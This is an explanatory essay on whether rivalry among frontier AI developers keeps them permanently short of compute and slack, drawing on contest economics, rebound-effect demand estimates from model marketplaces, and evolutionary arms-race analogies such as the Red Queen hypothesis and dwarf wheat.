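# Whether competition keeps AI developers permanently short of resources

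## What it means for an AI developer to be short of resources

Companies that build large AI models depend on *compute*, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. They use compute to train a model, and then use more each time the finished model answers a question, which is called *inference*. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Frontier developers often report that they have too little compute. This matters to people other than their shareholders, because a company with no resources to spare may find it hard to fund safety work, and harder still to slow down while its rivals carry on.

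Developers can be short of resources even though a given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper, because the best models keep getting more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through standard tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the best models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and produced far more text while reasoning their way to an answer.

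Frontier developers always want the best resources available. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both ration compute. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's model Claude used up a five-hour allowance in twenty minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* OpenAI also rations compute internally. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that compute had been scarce inside the company for many years, and that its most intense internal conversations were about who gets it.

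### What is scarce, and what it could go to

An AI developer can run short of four resources: compute, money, skilled staff and time before release. It can't freely turn one into another.

An AI developer can be rich and still lack chips, partly because chips arrive only after a delay. Developers also often have to pay for capacity before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. A company that orders too little loses customers to its rivals, and one that orders far too much could go bankrupt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against overbuying. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Physical supply looks like a more likely obstacle. Lennart Heim, a researcher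 on AI and compute policy, told Scientific American that the makers of chips, memory and gas turbines can't expand as fast as software companies are used to.

Skilled researchers are so scarce that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, hand-delivered soup to some of them along with enormous pay offers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Developers can also be short of time before release, which, unlike chips or researchers, they can't get by spending more money. Another month of testing may need few chips and few people, but a rival can release its own model during that month.

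Serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety work all compete for these resources. Heim thinks it is more useful to compare research and development with serving customers than to compare training with inference, as people outside the industry tend to do, because researchers also need compute to try out ideas. He cited reports that research and development took about 60 percent of compute. Anthropic estimated in its share-offering documents that serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

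Safety work is harder to find in such a breakdown. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips do under headings that include research and development, inference for outside customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. Safety work falls under at least two of these, since watching models for misuse is monitoring and studying how to make them safer is research. Measuring how much compute goes to safety therefore requires deciding which research counts as safety work.

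Research and products compete for the same compute. In March 2025 OpenAI launched an image generator that became far more popular than the company had planned for, and it moved compute away from research to keep the product running. Brockman called this "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo. Economists would say that compute was a *binding constraint* on OpenAI, meaning a limit that would change the firm's choices if it were relaxed a little. With more chips that month, OpenAI could have kept the product running without taking compute from its researchers.

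### Three meanings of "short of resources"

People who call an AI developer resource constrained may mean any of three things, and they can easily give evidence for one but draw a conclusion that depends on another.

People who say an AI developer is short of resources may mean only that the company has a budget. Every firm in every industry has one, even a firm with no competitors, so in this sense the claim isn't specific to AI.

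People who say an AI developer is short of resources may mean that some resource is very valuable to the company at the moment. The usual measure of this is the *shadow price*, which is what one more unit of the resource would be worth to the company. If one more hour on a chip would let a developer earn $5 from customers it now turns away, the shadow price of that hour is $5, whatever the developer pays for the hours it already has. If *V(C)* is the most value a developer can get out of an amount *C* of compute, the shadow price of compute is the slope of *V* at *C*. The slope is zero when more chips would sit idle.

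By this measure, frontier developers were short of compute in the spring of 2026. Heim observed that they preferred to limit each customer's use rather than raise prices, and a company that turns away paying customers at its posted price could evidently use more chips. The market price of an hour on an AI chip also rose by about 30 percent in the early months of the year, according to Epoch AI, most likely because of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also had other users to outbid, since the five with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

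But a shadow price applies to a particular date, and one that is high today could be low in two years. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans accepts that the market has been short of capacity since 2022 but calls the situation transitory. Evans points to a trillion dollars or more of coming data-centre investment, and notes that the crunch of early 2026 came from sudden demand in essentially one field, software development.

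In the strongest sense, a developer is short of resources if competition forces it to spend whatever it saves whenever it becomes more efficient. This leaves it without *slack*, meaning money, compute, staff or time that it can divert or leave idle without losing ground to rivals. A developer far enough ahead to spend an extra month on testing and still release first has a month of slack.

A developer can have both slack and a high shadow price, which is one reason to keep the meanings apart. That same leading developer could probably profit well from every extra chip it was offered. It could also give a tenth of its present chips to safety researchers and keep its lead. So we learn little about whether a company has room to be careful from its report that it could use more compute.

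Competition might use up the compute that a more efficient technique frees. Suppose two developers have 100 units of compute each, and each needs 90 to match the other's model, which leaves 10 to spare. Then both learn a technique that halves the compute needed for any given model. The old model now takes 45 units, so each developer has 55 to spare. But if one of them puts 90 units into a more demanding model, the other must also use 90 to keep up, and both are back to 10 spare units. Their models are better, which may please their customers, but neither developer has gained on the other.

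In this example compute is a *positional good*, meaning that its value to its owner depends on how much others have. Brockman described real compute in much the same way at a conference, suggesting that if the leading companies' models keep improving quickly and at about the same pace, the company with the most compute will win in the end (Big Technology, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*). The two developers are in an *arms race*, in which each side's improvement gives the other a reason to improve, as when a company loses customers to a better coding model and trains a better one of its own.

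Only this strongest meaning supports the word "permanently", because it is the only one in which something renews the shortage each time it eases. Several years of shortage would not establish it, since ordinary demand could cause them without any rivalry. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity for inference is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the available proxies for demand (counts of *tokens*, the pieces of text that models read and write) are growing about tenfold. If those trends held, a monopolist would run short of chips too. The estimates are very uncertain, and the same analysis found that existing chips could probably still have served all the world's tokens with a leading open model, provided the requests were not too long.

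### The argument in four steps

The worry about permanent scarcity comes down to an argument with four steps:

1. Efficiency rises, so that a developer gets more from each chip and each dollar.
2. Rivals reinvest the gain in better models or better service, and each developer has to do the same.
3. No slack remains at any frontier developer once this has happened.
4. Safety and restraint suffer, because they were what slack would have paid for.

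If steps 1 to 3 kept repeating, the scarcity would last. Step 4 is a separate claim about who bears the burden. Any of the four steps could be false while the others are true, so it helps to know what would count as evidence against each.

Rising efficiency is the easiest step to check. It would fail if the price of a given level of performance leveled off, or if the price kept falling only because sellers accepted thinner profits, since nobody would then be getting more out of a chip. Gundlach and colleagues tested for the second possibility by looking separately at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so sellers can't charge much above cost. After they also removed the effect of falling hardware prices, a gain of about threefold a year remained, which they credit to better algorithms. The overall price of a given score on the science test fell 31-fold a year among the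 highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest. Still, efficiency seems to have risen over the period they studied.

If developers kept their savings as profit instead of reinvesting them, their spending on compute would stay flat and their models would not get larger. So far that spending has risen steeply, but it is less clear that rivals are the reason. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), invokes the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. In Friar's account, customers find new uses for cheaper AI and the company grows to serve them, which would happen even without rivals such as Anthropic. Checking whether a developer's spending follows its rivals' moves or its own customers' orders would help separate the two explanations. In at least one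 case, a developer may have responded to a rival. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its limits. But that is a single promise to customers, and it is weak evidence of how either company plans its data centres.

Surplus chips at a frontier developer would count against the claim that no slack remains, and so would a developer that kept its place in the race while giving a large part of its compute to something else. One frontier developer has had chips it could not use well. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites. It rented the facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). This refutes the claim that no developer ever has anything to spare. It is consistent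 with the weaker claim that the leading companies as a group had nothing to spare, because a competitor took the chips.

The news from the end of 2026 fits the argument less well. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November, describes a sudden oversupply. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, which The Information published a few days later, draws on brokers who deal in chips. The brokers were describing AI startups, which may be far from the frontier, and a few weeks of falling rents could easily reverse. But step 3 would be in serious doubt if a frontier developer turned out to be renting out servers too, and had no botched data centre to explain it.

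Step 4, the last step, needs evidence about safety itself. One measure is the *safety share*, the fraction of a developer's compute or budget that goes to safety work. If it held steady or rose in the months when compute was tightest, scarcity would not be causing the damage the argument predicts. Friar expects something similar, writing that growth funds continued investment in research, infrastructure and safety. The argument can still be right if growth does this, because if a company's compute quadruples and its safety researchers get twice as much as before, their share has halved. Step 4 could also fail because a developer with ample slack might spend all of it on capability, in which case more slack would not have helped safety. A revealing case of restraint would be a company that held back a finished model for further testing while a rival was about to release one just as good.

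## How rivalry and demand can absorb a saving

A developer that learns to get more from each chip could keep the saving, but it might have to reinvest it to stop rivals from overtaking it. It might also want to reinvest, because customers buy so much more of a cheaper product that the company needs every chip it has freed. Economists model the pressure from rivals as a *contest*, in which each side's chance of a prize depends on its effort relative to the others'. They call the customers' response a *rebound effect*. Either can explain why a company's spending on compute doesn't fall, but they leave the company with very different amounts of spare money.

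### A contest for a fixed prize

The usual model of a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who wanted to know how much people would spend to win favours such as a government monopoly. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the same model to elections, lawsuits, wars and patents.

Suppose that *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*. A firm that buys *x* units of effort at a cost of *c* each wins with probability *x/X*, where *X* is the effort of all the firms together, its own included. Its expected profit is

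*V·x/X − c·x*

For AI developers, the prize might be the profit from having the best coding model, and effort might be the useful computation that goes into it. A better algorithm or a cheaper chip lowers *c*.

Each extra unit of effort improves a firm's chance of winning, but by less than the one before. So the firm adds effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by what that unit costs, which happens when *V(X − x)/X² = c*. If all *n* firms are alike, *X* equals *n·x*, so *x = V(n − 1)/(n²c)*. Multiplying by *c* shows that each firm spends *V(n − 1)/n²* and that all of them together spend *V(n − 1)/n*. Neither amount depends on the unit cost.

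If two firms compete for a prize of 100 and effort costs 1 per unit, each firm buys 25 units, spends 25, wins half the time and expects a profit of 25. When the cost halves to 0.5, each firm buys 50 units, but its spending, chance of winning and expected profit don't change.

Both firms would be better off if they kept their effort at 25 units, since each would then spend 12.5 and expect a profit of 37.5. But if one firm does this, the other can raise its effort to about 46 units, win roughly 65 percent of the time and expect a profit of 41.8. Each firm gains a little by reinvesting most of its saving, but once both have done so, the whole saving is gone.

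The same thing can happen to firms that can't buy more chips, like the two developers with 100 units of compute each in the earlier example.

A firm gets some relief if it alone becomes more efficient. If one firm's cost per unit falls to 0.5 while its rival still pays 1, the efficient firm buys 44.4 units and the rival buys 22.2, so both spend 22.2. The efficient firm wins two times in three and its expected profit rises from 25 to 44.4, while its rival's falls to 11.1. Total spending drops from 50 to 44.4, because extra effort does less for either firm when the contest is lopsided.

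If the rival then copies the technique, both firms go back to spending 25 and expecting 25. The relief lasts only while the technique stays private, so the efficient firm has a reason to look for another one.

### More rivals, sharper contests and growing prizes

*Rent dissipation* is the share of a prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it. In the two-firm example it is one half. It rises with the number of firms, although each firm spends less because its chance of winning is smaller:

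| Firms | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Spending also depends on how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. In the basic model, a firm with twice its rival's effort wins two times in three. To make effort matter more or less, economists raise each firm's effort to a power *ε* before comparing them. Twice the effort then wins four times in five when *ε* is 2, but only about 59 percent of the time when *ε* is 0.5. When *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, their total spending becomes *εV(n − 1)/n*. Two firms competing for a prize of 100 therefore spend a total of 25 if *ε* is 0.5, 50 if it is 1, and 100 if it is 2, which leaves them no expected profit.

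Competition between AI models seems fairly decisive, at least among buyers who can switch easily. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from many developers. They estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another (roughly the gap between an average model and one in the top sixth) gets about fifteen times the share of use at the same price. A contest in compute is probably less decisive, because each doubling of compute tends to bring a smaller improvement in the model. Customers with long contracts also switch more slowly than OpenRouter's.

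The prize can also grow, since better models can be worth more to everyone who uses them. Corchón models this by adding an amount *a* to the prize for every unit of effort that any firm makes. Each firm then spends *c/(c − a)* times what it would with a fixed prize, and this multiple rises as the cost of effort, *c*, falls. With two firms, a starting prize of 100 and *a* equal to 0.25, cutting the cost of effort from 1 to 0.5 raises each firm's spending from 33.3 to 50 and the prize from about 117 to 150.

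In this version, firms spend more after an efficiency gain, which is closer to what AI developers have done than constant spending is. Yet each firm's expected profit stays at 25, the same as when the prize didn't grow. This exact cancellation depends on the prize growing linearly, so the result is best treated as an illustration. If *c* fell as low as *a*, effort would cover its own cost and the model would set no limit on it.

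High rent dissipation doesn't have to mean waste. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing useful, which a government might want to stop, from contests such as research races, which it might want to subsidise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a developer improves an AI model, the profit it takes from rivals is about three quarters of the benefit that buyers get without paying for it. If rivals' strategies stay the same, this implies that developers invest too little from society's point of view. But the comparison counts only profits, buyers' gains and the cost of compute, so it leaves out the risk of a catastrophe, which some other contest models include.

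### Spending can stay constant while firms have slack

In the two-firm contest, each firm spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. It could give 10 of that profit to safety researchers without changing its chance of winning. So if developers become more efficient and their spending doesn't fall, they may still have slack, in the same amount as before.

Whether a firm can use this profit in time is less clear. If the winner takes the whole prize, it gains 75 and the loser loses 25, and neither has any profit until the contest ends. But as Corchón points out, a firm's chance of winning can also represent its share of the prize. In that case, each firm receives 50 and is certain to keep 25. A developer that sells subscriptions while it trains its next model is probably closer to the second case, although it may rely on investors to cover losses in the meantime.

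A firm can also have spare money without having spare compute. Suppose the firm can't buy more chips, and moves a tenth of its 25 units of effort to safety research. Its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to about 47 percent. The firm loses only a little ground to its rival, but it would have lost none if it could have bought extra chips out of profit. The contest model therefore gives some support to the idea that rivalry leaves firms with no spare compute, and much less to the idea that it leaves them with no spare money.

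New entrants could also absorb the money. Suppose a firm must pay 4 to enter the contest. With fewer than five firms, each expects a profit of more than 4 before paying the entry fee, so others have a reason to join. With five, each expects exactly 4 and breaks even after the fee. Together, the five firms spend 80 on effort and 20 on entry, which is the whole prize. Frontier AI has far fewer serious contestants than most industries, presumably because a competitive first model costs so much. The small number of contestants is one reason to expect some profit to survive.

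### The rebound effect

The Jevons paradox, unlike the contest, can occur without rivals. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient coal engines had increased the use of coal, because they made it worth burning for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: the use of a resource has to become more efficient, and demand for what it produces has to respond to price.

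The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, the quantity people buy is proportional to *p* to the power −*e*, where *p* is the price. Their total spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to *p* to the power 1 − *e*.

Suppose an AI company learns to answer each question with half the compute, and halves its price to match. If the elasticity *e* is 1.5, customers ask 2.83 times as many questions, so their total spending and the company's compute use both rise by 41 percent. If *e* is 0.5, customers ask only 1.41 times as many questions, so both fall by 29 percent. There is still a rebound, because compute use would have halved if customers had asked no extra questions. But it is too small to produce the Jevons paradox, which requires *e* to be above 1.

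A monopolist would see the same increase in use. When *e* is 1.5, a monopolist's most profitable price is three times its unit cost, so if its cost halves, it halves its price. It then sells 2.83 times as much at half the profit per sale, and its profit rises by 41 percent. In the contest, the same halving of cost left both firms' profits unchanged. A company facing a strong rebound can therefore be short of chips but have plenty of money, and it could in principle reserve some chips for safety work without a rival overtaking it.

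How strongly demand responds can change as a technology matures. Computation in the world's data centres grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, but their electricity use grew by only about 6 percent, according to figures that Wiesner and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that most studies of energy find a rebound too small to cancel the original saving. Spending on computers rose to about 1 percent of GDP by 2000 while the price of computation collapsed, then fell as a share of GDP. One possible explanation is that people had most of the computing they wanted, since someone who owns a mobile phone has little use for another.

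AI may be different. Epoch AI expects cheaper AI to raise spending on compute for as long as AI can take over more kinds of human work, since companies could then move money from wages to compute. Wiesner and colleagues argue that models that reason at length have no natural saturation point, because more computation keeps giving better answers. They expect developers to reinvest the savings from even a thousandfold improvement in software.

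Customers will pay for a better answer only if it is worth more to them than the extra cost, and for many tasks it doesn't seem to be. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most use on OpenRouter went to models well below the best available. Programmers tended to use models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used weaker, cheaper ones. Demand for more capable models could grow quickly in programming after it has levelled off in translation.

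### How much demand responds to price

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing companies that serve the same open-weight model at different prices. After adjusting for differences in speed and other features, they found that a company that charged 1 percent less served about 1.1 percent more tokens. Some of this difference may come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to a cheaper provider, rather than from customers' choices.

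The elasticity of 1.1 almost certainly doesn't apply to the whole market, where it would be just enough for the Jevons paradox. When a customer moves to a cheaper seller, that seller's sales rise but the market's total doesn't, so a single seller faces a larger elasticity than all sellers together. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against the paradox in the short run.

Zhang and colleagues compared different models instead of different sellers of one model, and got a wider range of elasticity estimates. Comparing models on sale at the same time gave 0.69. Tracking what happened after developers changed the price of an existing model gave 0.87, with a plausible range from about 0.4 to 1.5. Working backwards from developers' profit margins, on the assumption that developers set the most profitable price, gave figures of up to about 2. The lowest estimate is probably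 too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, and because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price. All of these estimates include customers who switch between models, so they too overstate how much the whole market responds to price.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though it reports some evidence of the Jevons paradox among very cheap and fast models. People used these models for so many more tasks that total token use rose. But a rise in tokens alone doesn't establish the paradox, because total compute can still fall. If the compute per token and the price both halve, an elasticity of 0.5 means that token use rises by 41 percent and total compute falls by 29 percent.

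These are mostly short-run estimates. The response could be much larger over a longer period, because companies can take months to redesign their work around a cheaper model. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price buyers paid per token stayed fairly steady during 2025, because they moved to better models. Buyers used lower prices to get higher quality as well as more tokens, which a simple elasticity doesn't capture.

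The long-run elasticity of demand could be above 1, but nobody has measured it well enough to be confident. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI fell by 71 percent a year. Weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Attributing all that growth to price would imply an elasticity of almost 3, but OpenRouter was a young marketplace that was gaining customers anyway, and AI models gained new capabilities over the same period.

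### Telling rebound from rivalry

In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by about 80 percent and the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20 percent, three weeks after launching them. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes efficiency gains behind the cuts, including engineering that helped lower the cost of serving a model by 20 percent. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. These explanations could both be right, since greater efficiency would make the cuts affordable and competition would give OpenAI a reason to pass the savings on.

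The cuts overlapped with a temporary 50 percent discount on OpenRouter, and for most of that time the combined discounts were 60 percent for Terra and 90 percent for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, a more expensive GPT-5.6 model with no discount at the time, rose by only 11 percent. Taken at face value, these numbers imply price elasticities of roughly 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

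Much of the increase, though, was probably business that OpenAI took from other companies. Terra and Luna together rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and about three quarters of that gain came from other developers' share. But shares always add up to 100 percent, so the other developers' shares would have fallen even if every additional token had come from a new task. To measure how much demand was new, we would need to compare total use with what it would have been without the discount. Most large developers' token counts rose during the discount, though Anthropic's didn't, so some of the demand was probably new.

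The models were also so new that customers were still discovering them. When the temporary discount ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, but over the next six days their average daily use was 38 percent higher than it had been during the discount. The price change can't explain that growth, which suggests that ordinary adoption also accounted for some of the earlier increase and that the implied elasticities are too high.

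Demirer and colleagues found that total use of OpenRouter mostly stayed on trend when a major new model came out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained almost exactly as much use as its predecessor lost, but Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash became popular without immediately taking use from other models. The Claude release looks like substitution and the Gemini release looks more like new demand, although neither was a controlled experiment.

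The test mentioned earlier is whether a developer's own spending on compute follows rivals' moves or customers' orders. If rebound is the cause, spending should also rise in a market where the developer has no close competitor. Profits would also help distinguish rebound from rivalry. A saving that every developer shares should raise profits if demand is elastic and competition is weak, but rivalry should remove most of that increase.

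Research spending is harder to classify than spending on customers. A developer may train a larger model because a rival is about to do so, or because a better algorithm has made the larger model profitable in itself. Epoch AI emphasises the second reason, which it calls a *performance effect*. Algorithmic progress raises the performance a developer can expect from a big training run, which would make such runs more attractive even to a monopolist.

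### Who benefits from greater efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, also use the term *performance effect*, but slightly more broadly, and they describe an *access effect* as well. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality as the cost falls. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount can train a better model than before. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. A student could then afford the old result, and a company that still had $1,000 to spend could aim for a better one.

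Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a smaller company and a research group with very little money. The large developer reaches a new capability first. As efficiency improves, the smaller company reaches it too, and eventually the research group does. By then the large developer has more advanced capabilities, because the same improvements have raised the best performance its budget can buy. So falling costs can spread AI widely without reducing the leader's advantage.

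In the contest, the performance effect lets existing firms make more effort for the same money, and the access effect may let more firms enter. If efficiency cuts the entry fee in the earlier example from 4 to 1, ten firms enter instead of five, and together they spend 90 on effort instead of 80. This assumes that the new firms can compete for the same prize. Pilz and colleagues think that smaller companies may specialise instead, as some did with models for finance or coding. The leaders would then face less extra competition than the number of new developers suggests. Still, cheap Chinese models have put pressure on OpenAI's prices, so a competitor can affect the leaders without matching the best model.

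The simple version of this account assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same efficiency gains. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best techniques secret, both of which would widen their lead. Releasing a model's weights would narrow that lead, because others could then use the model without paying to train it.

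The leader's advantage also depends on having something better to build. In markets like automated trading, where a tiny advantage over competitors can be worth a great deal, developers have a reason to reinvest almost any gain. But programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has had little practical value since. A company that finds a cheaper way to read digits can't use the saving to get much further ahead, so it may as well keep the money.

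## What evolutionary arms races show

In the contest model, rivals can all become more efficient and still make no more profit than before. Biologists have been looking for the same pattern among species for half a century, in records that span far more time than any industry has existed.

### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published data on how long groups of related organisms had lasted before dying out. The data covered 25,000 groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He had wanted to show that groups become more likely to die out as they age, but found that age made no difference, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017).

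Van Valen worked with *survivorship curves*, which plot the share of groups still alive at each age. If the risk of extinction is constant, the share that survives to age *x* is *e* to the power −*ax*, where *a* is the extinction rate, and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a tenth of the genera (groups of closely related species) in an order of mammals die out every million years, then of 100 genera, 90 remain after one million years, 81 after two and about 35 after ten. A genus that has lasted ten million years is as likely as a new one to disappear in the next million.

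This is odd if natural selection improves species, because an old lineage has had longer to improve. Van Valen proposed that its competitors, predators and parasites improve too. Each species' gain makes life harder for the others, which have to adapt just to keep their position. He called this the *Red Queen hypothesis*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. He wrote that "no species can ever win and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers" (quoted in Žliobaitė, *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, 2024).

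The hypothesis, like the simplest contest, assumes a fixed prize. Van Valen argued in *Evolution as a zero-sum game for energy* (1980) that the energy available to a set of interacting organisms is roughly constant, so the others lose whatever energy one organism gains.

A straight survivorship curve is weak evidence for this mechanism. Radioactive atoms also decay at a constant rate, and they don't compete with each other. A fairly straight curve can hide differences in extinction risk. In simulations for *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), Van Valen mixed equal numbers of groups with different extinction rates and found the mixture hard to detect unless the rates differed by a factor of about three.

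The evidence that extinction risk stays constant with age is mixed. Žliobaitė found straight lines for species in all six of the largest orders of fossil mammals, as constant risk predicts. But younger species of sharks and rays were more likely to die out, as Nautilus reported in *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species' Extinction* (2025). Among insects, age made no difference in stable periods, but older lineages were more vulnerable during the end-Permian mass extinction, according to *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*.

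Older genera of marine animals have also tended to survive better, so their risk of extinction wasn't constant. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested whether this could happen without genera becoming tougher over time. They simulated genera that each had a fixed toughness, and added some luck to every extinction. The fragile genera died early, so the old ones that remained were mostly tough. The simulated survival rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, and letting toughness grow over time barely improved the match, so there was no sign that lineages had become safer by adapting for longer. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, points out that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with a higher risk among young species.

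Fossils of large mammals suggest that rivals can stop a group from expanding without driving it extinct. Žliobaitė and her colleagues used the number of genera at each site to measure competition and the shape of the animals' teeth to measure environmental change. In Europe, competition had a correlation of 0.86 with the rate at which genera reached their widest distribution and began to decline, but only 0.47 with the rate at which they died out. Extinction was more closely related to environmental change, at 0.63. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 time periods. North America had the same pattern with weaker correlations.

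### Races with unequal stakes

Van Valen described whole communities of species, while Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, looked at pairs of opponents and asked what might put one side ahead. One of their answers is the *life-dinner principle*. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Natural selection therefore acts more strongly on the rabbit's speed than on the fox's, so rabbits may evolve to run faster than foxes.

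Rabbits and foxes are in an asymmetric race, because one side improves at escaping and the other at catching. In a symmetric race, both sides improve at the same thing, as when males of a species evolve larger antlers to fight each other. Competition between AI developers is mostly symmetric, but the stakes can still be unequal. A company that sells little except AI could fail if its models fell behind, whereas Google also has an advertising business. By the life-dinner principle, the specialised company has more reason to put everything into the race. Google may still win, because it can afford to spend more.

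### Trees, soybeans and dwarf wheat

A tree taller than its neighbours gets more light, but it has to build and maintain a trunk. If every tree in a forest stayed low, they could share the same light and use much less wood. *Plant height and evolutionary games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) treats height as a game theory problem, because the benefit of a given height depends on the heights of the plants around it. The paper describes the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as inefficient for plant growth, and attributes it to arms races.

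Suppose that two neighbouring trees share enough light for 100 units of growth, and that a low trunk takes 5 units to build and a tall one 20. If both stay low, each has 45 units left for leaves and seeds. If one grows tall, it captures enough light for 80 units and has 60 left, while its neighbour has 15. If both grow tall, each has 30. A tree does better by growing tall whatever its neighbour does, so both end up tall, and each has 15 units less than if both had stayed low.

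The trees eventually stop growing upwards, because another metre of trunk would use more resources than the extra light would bring in. They still have to maintain the wood they have, so a race can keep using up resources after it stops escalating. The race has left both trees with less than they would otherwise have, but each still has 30 units left for other things.

Plant roots can work the same way. In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (2001), Gersani, Brown and colleagues predicted that plants sharing soil would grow more root and produce less seed than plants growing alone, even with the same amount of soil per plant. They grew soybeans in a greenhouse, either alone or in pairs that shared twice the space. A plant growing alone gains little from extra roots, since they mostly take water and nutrients that its other roots would have reached. Extra roots gain it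 more in a shared pot, because some of what they take would have gone to the neighbour.

The soybeans in shared soil did grow more root and less seed. *Tragedy of the Commons in the Field* (O'Brien, 2009) put the usual reduction from such overgrowth at 20 to 30 percent. But each plant in a shared pot could spread through twice as much soil, which might have encouraged root growth even without a rival. Soybeans grown beside neighbours don't always produce less seed, and ecologists still disagree about how common the effect is.

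Dwarf wheat shows what can happen when an outsider stops the competition. In the mid-twentieth century, breeders developed wheat with much shorter stems, and farmers who planted it harvested more grain. A single dwarf plant in a field of tall wheat would do badly because its neighbours would shade it. Breeders avoided this problem by making the whole field short. They imposed a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once.

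The common rule does not account for all of the extra grain. Farmers also gave the new varieties more fertiliser, which would have raised yields anyway. Heavily fertilised tall wheat tends to fall over, and short stems help to prevent this. To isolate the benefit of restraint, an experimenter could give tall and dwarf wheat the same fertiliser and hold up the tall plants with netting. If the dwarf wheat still produced more grain, the likely reason would be that it had put less of its resources into stems. *Effects of intra-variety root competition and soil fertility on resource allocation*, which reports an experiment with an old and a modern wheat, describes this kind of wasteful competition in crops as still poorly understood.

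Someone also has to enforce the rule. Weeds can grow taller than dwarf wheat and shade it, so farmers have to keep them out of the field.

### Population growth

A gain in resources can disappear even if nobody uses it to get ahead of a rival. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when people can produce more food, more of their children survive, and the population grows until each person is about as poor as before.

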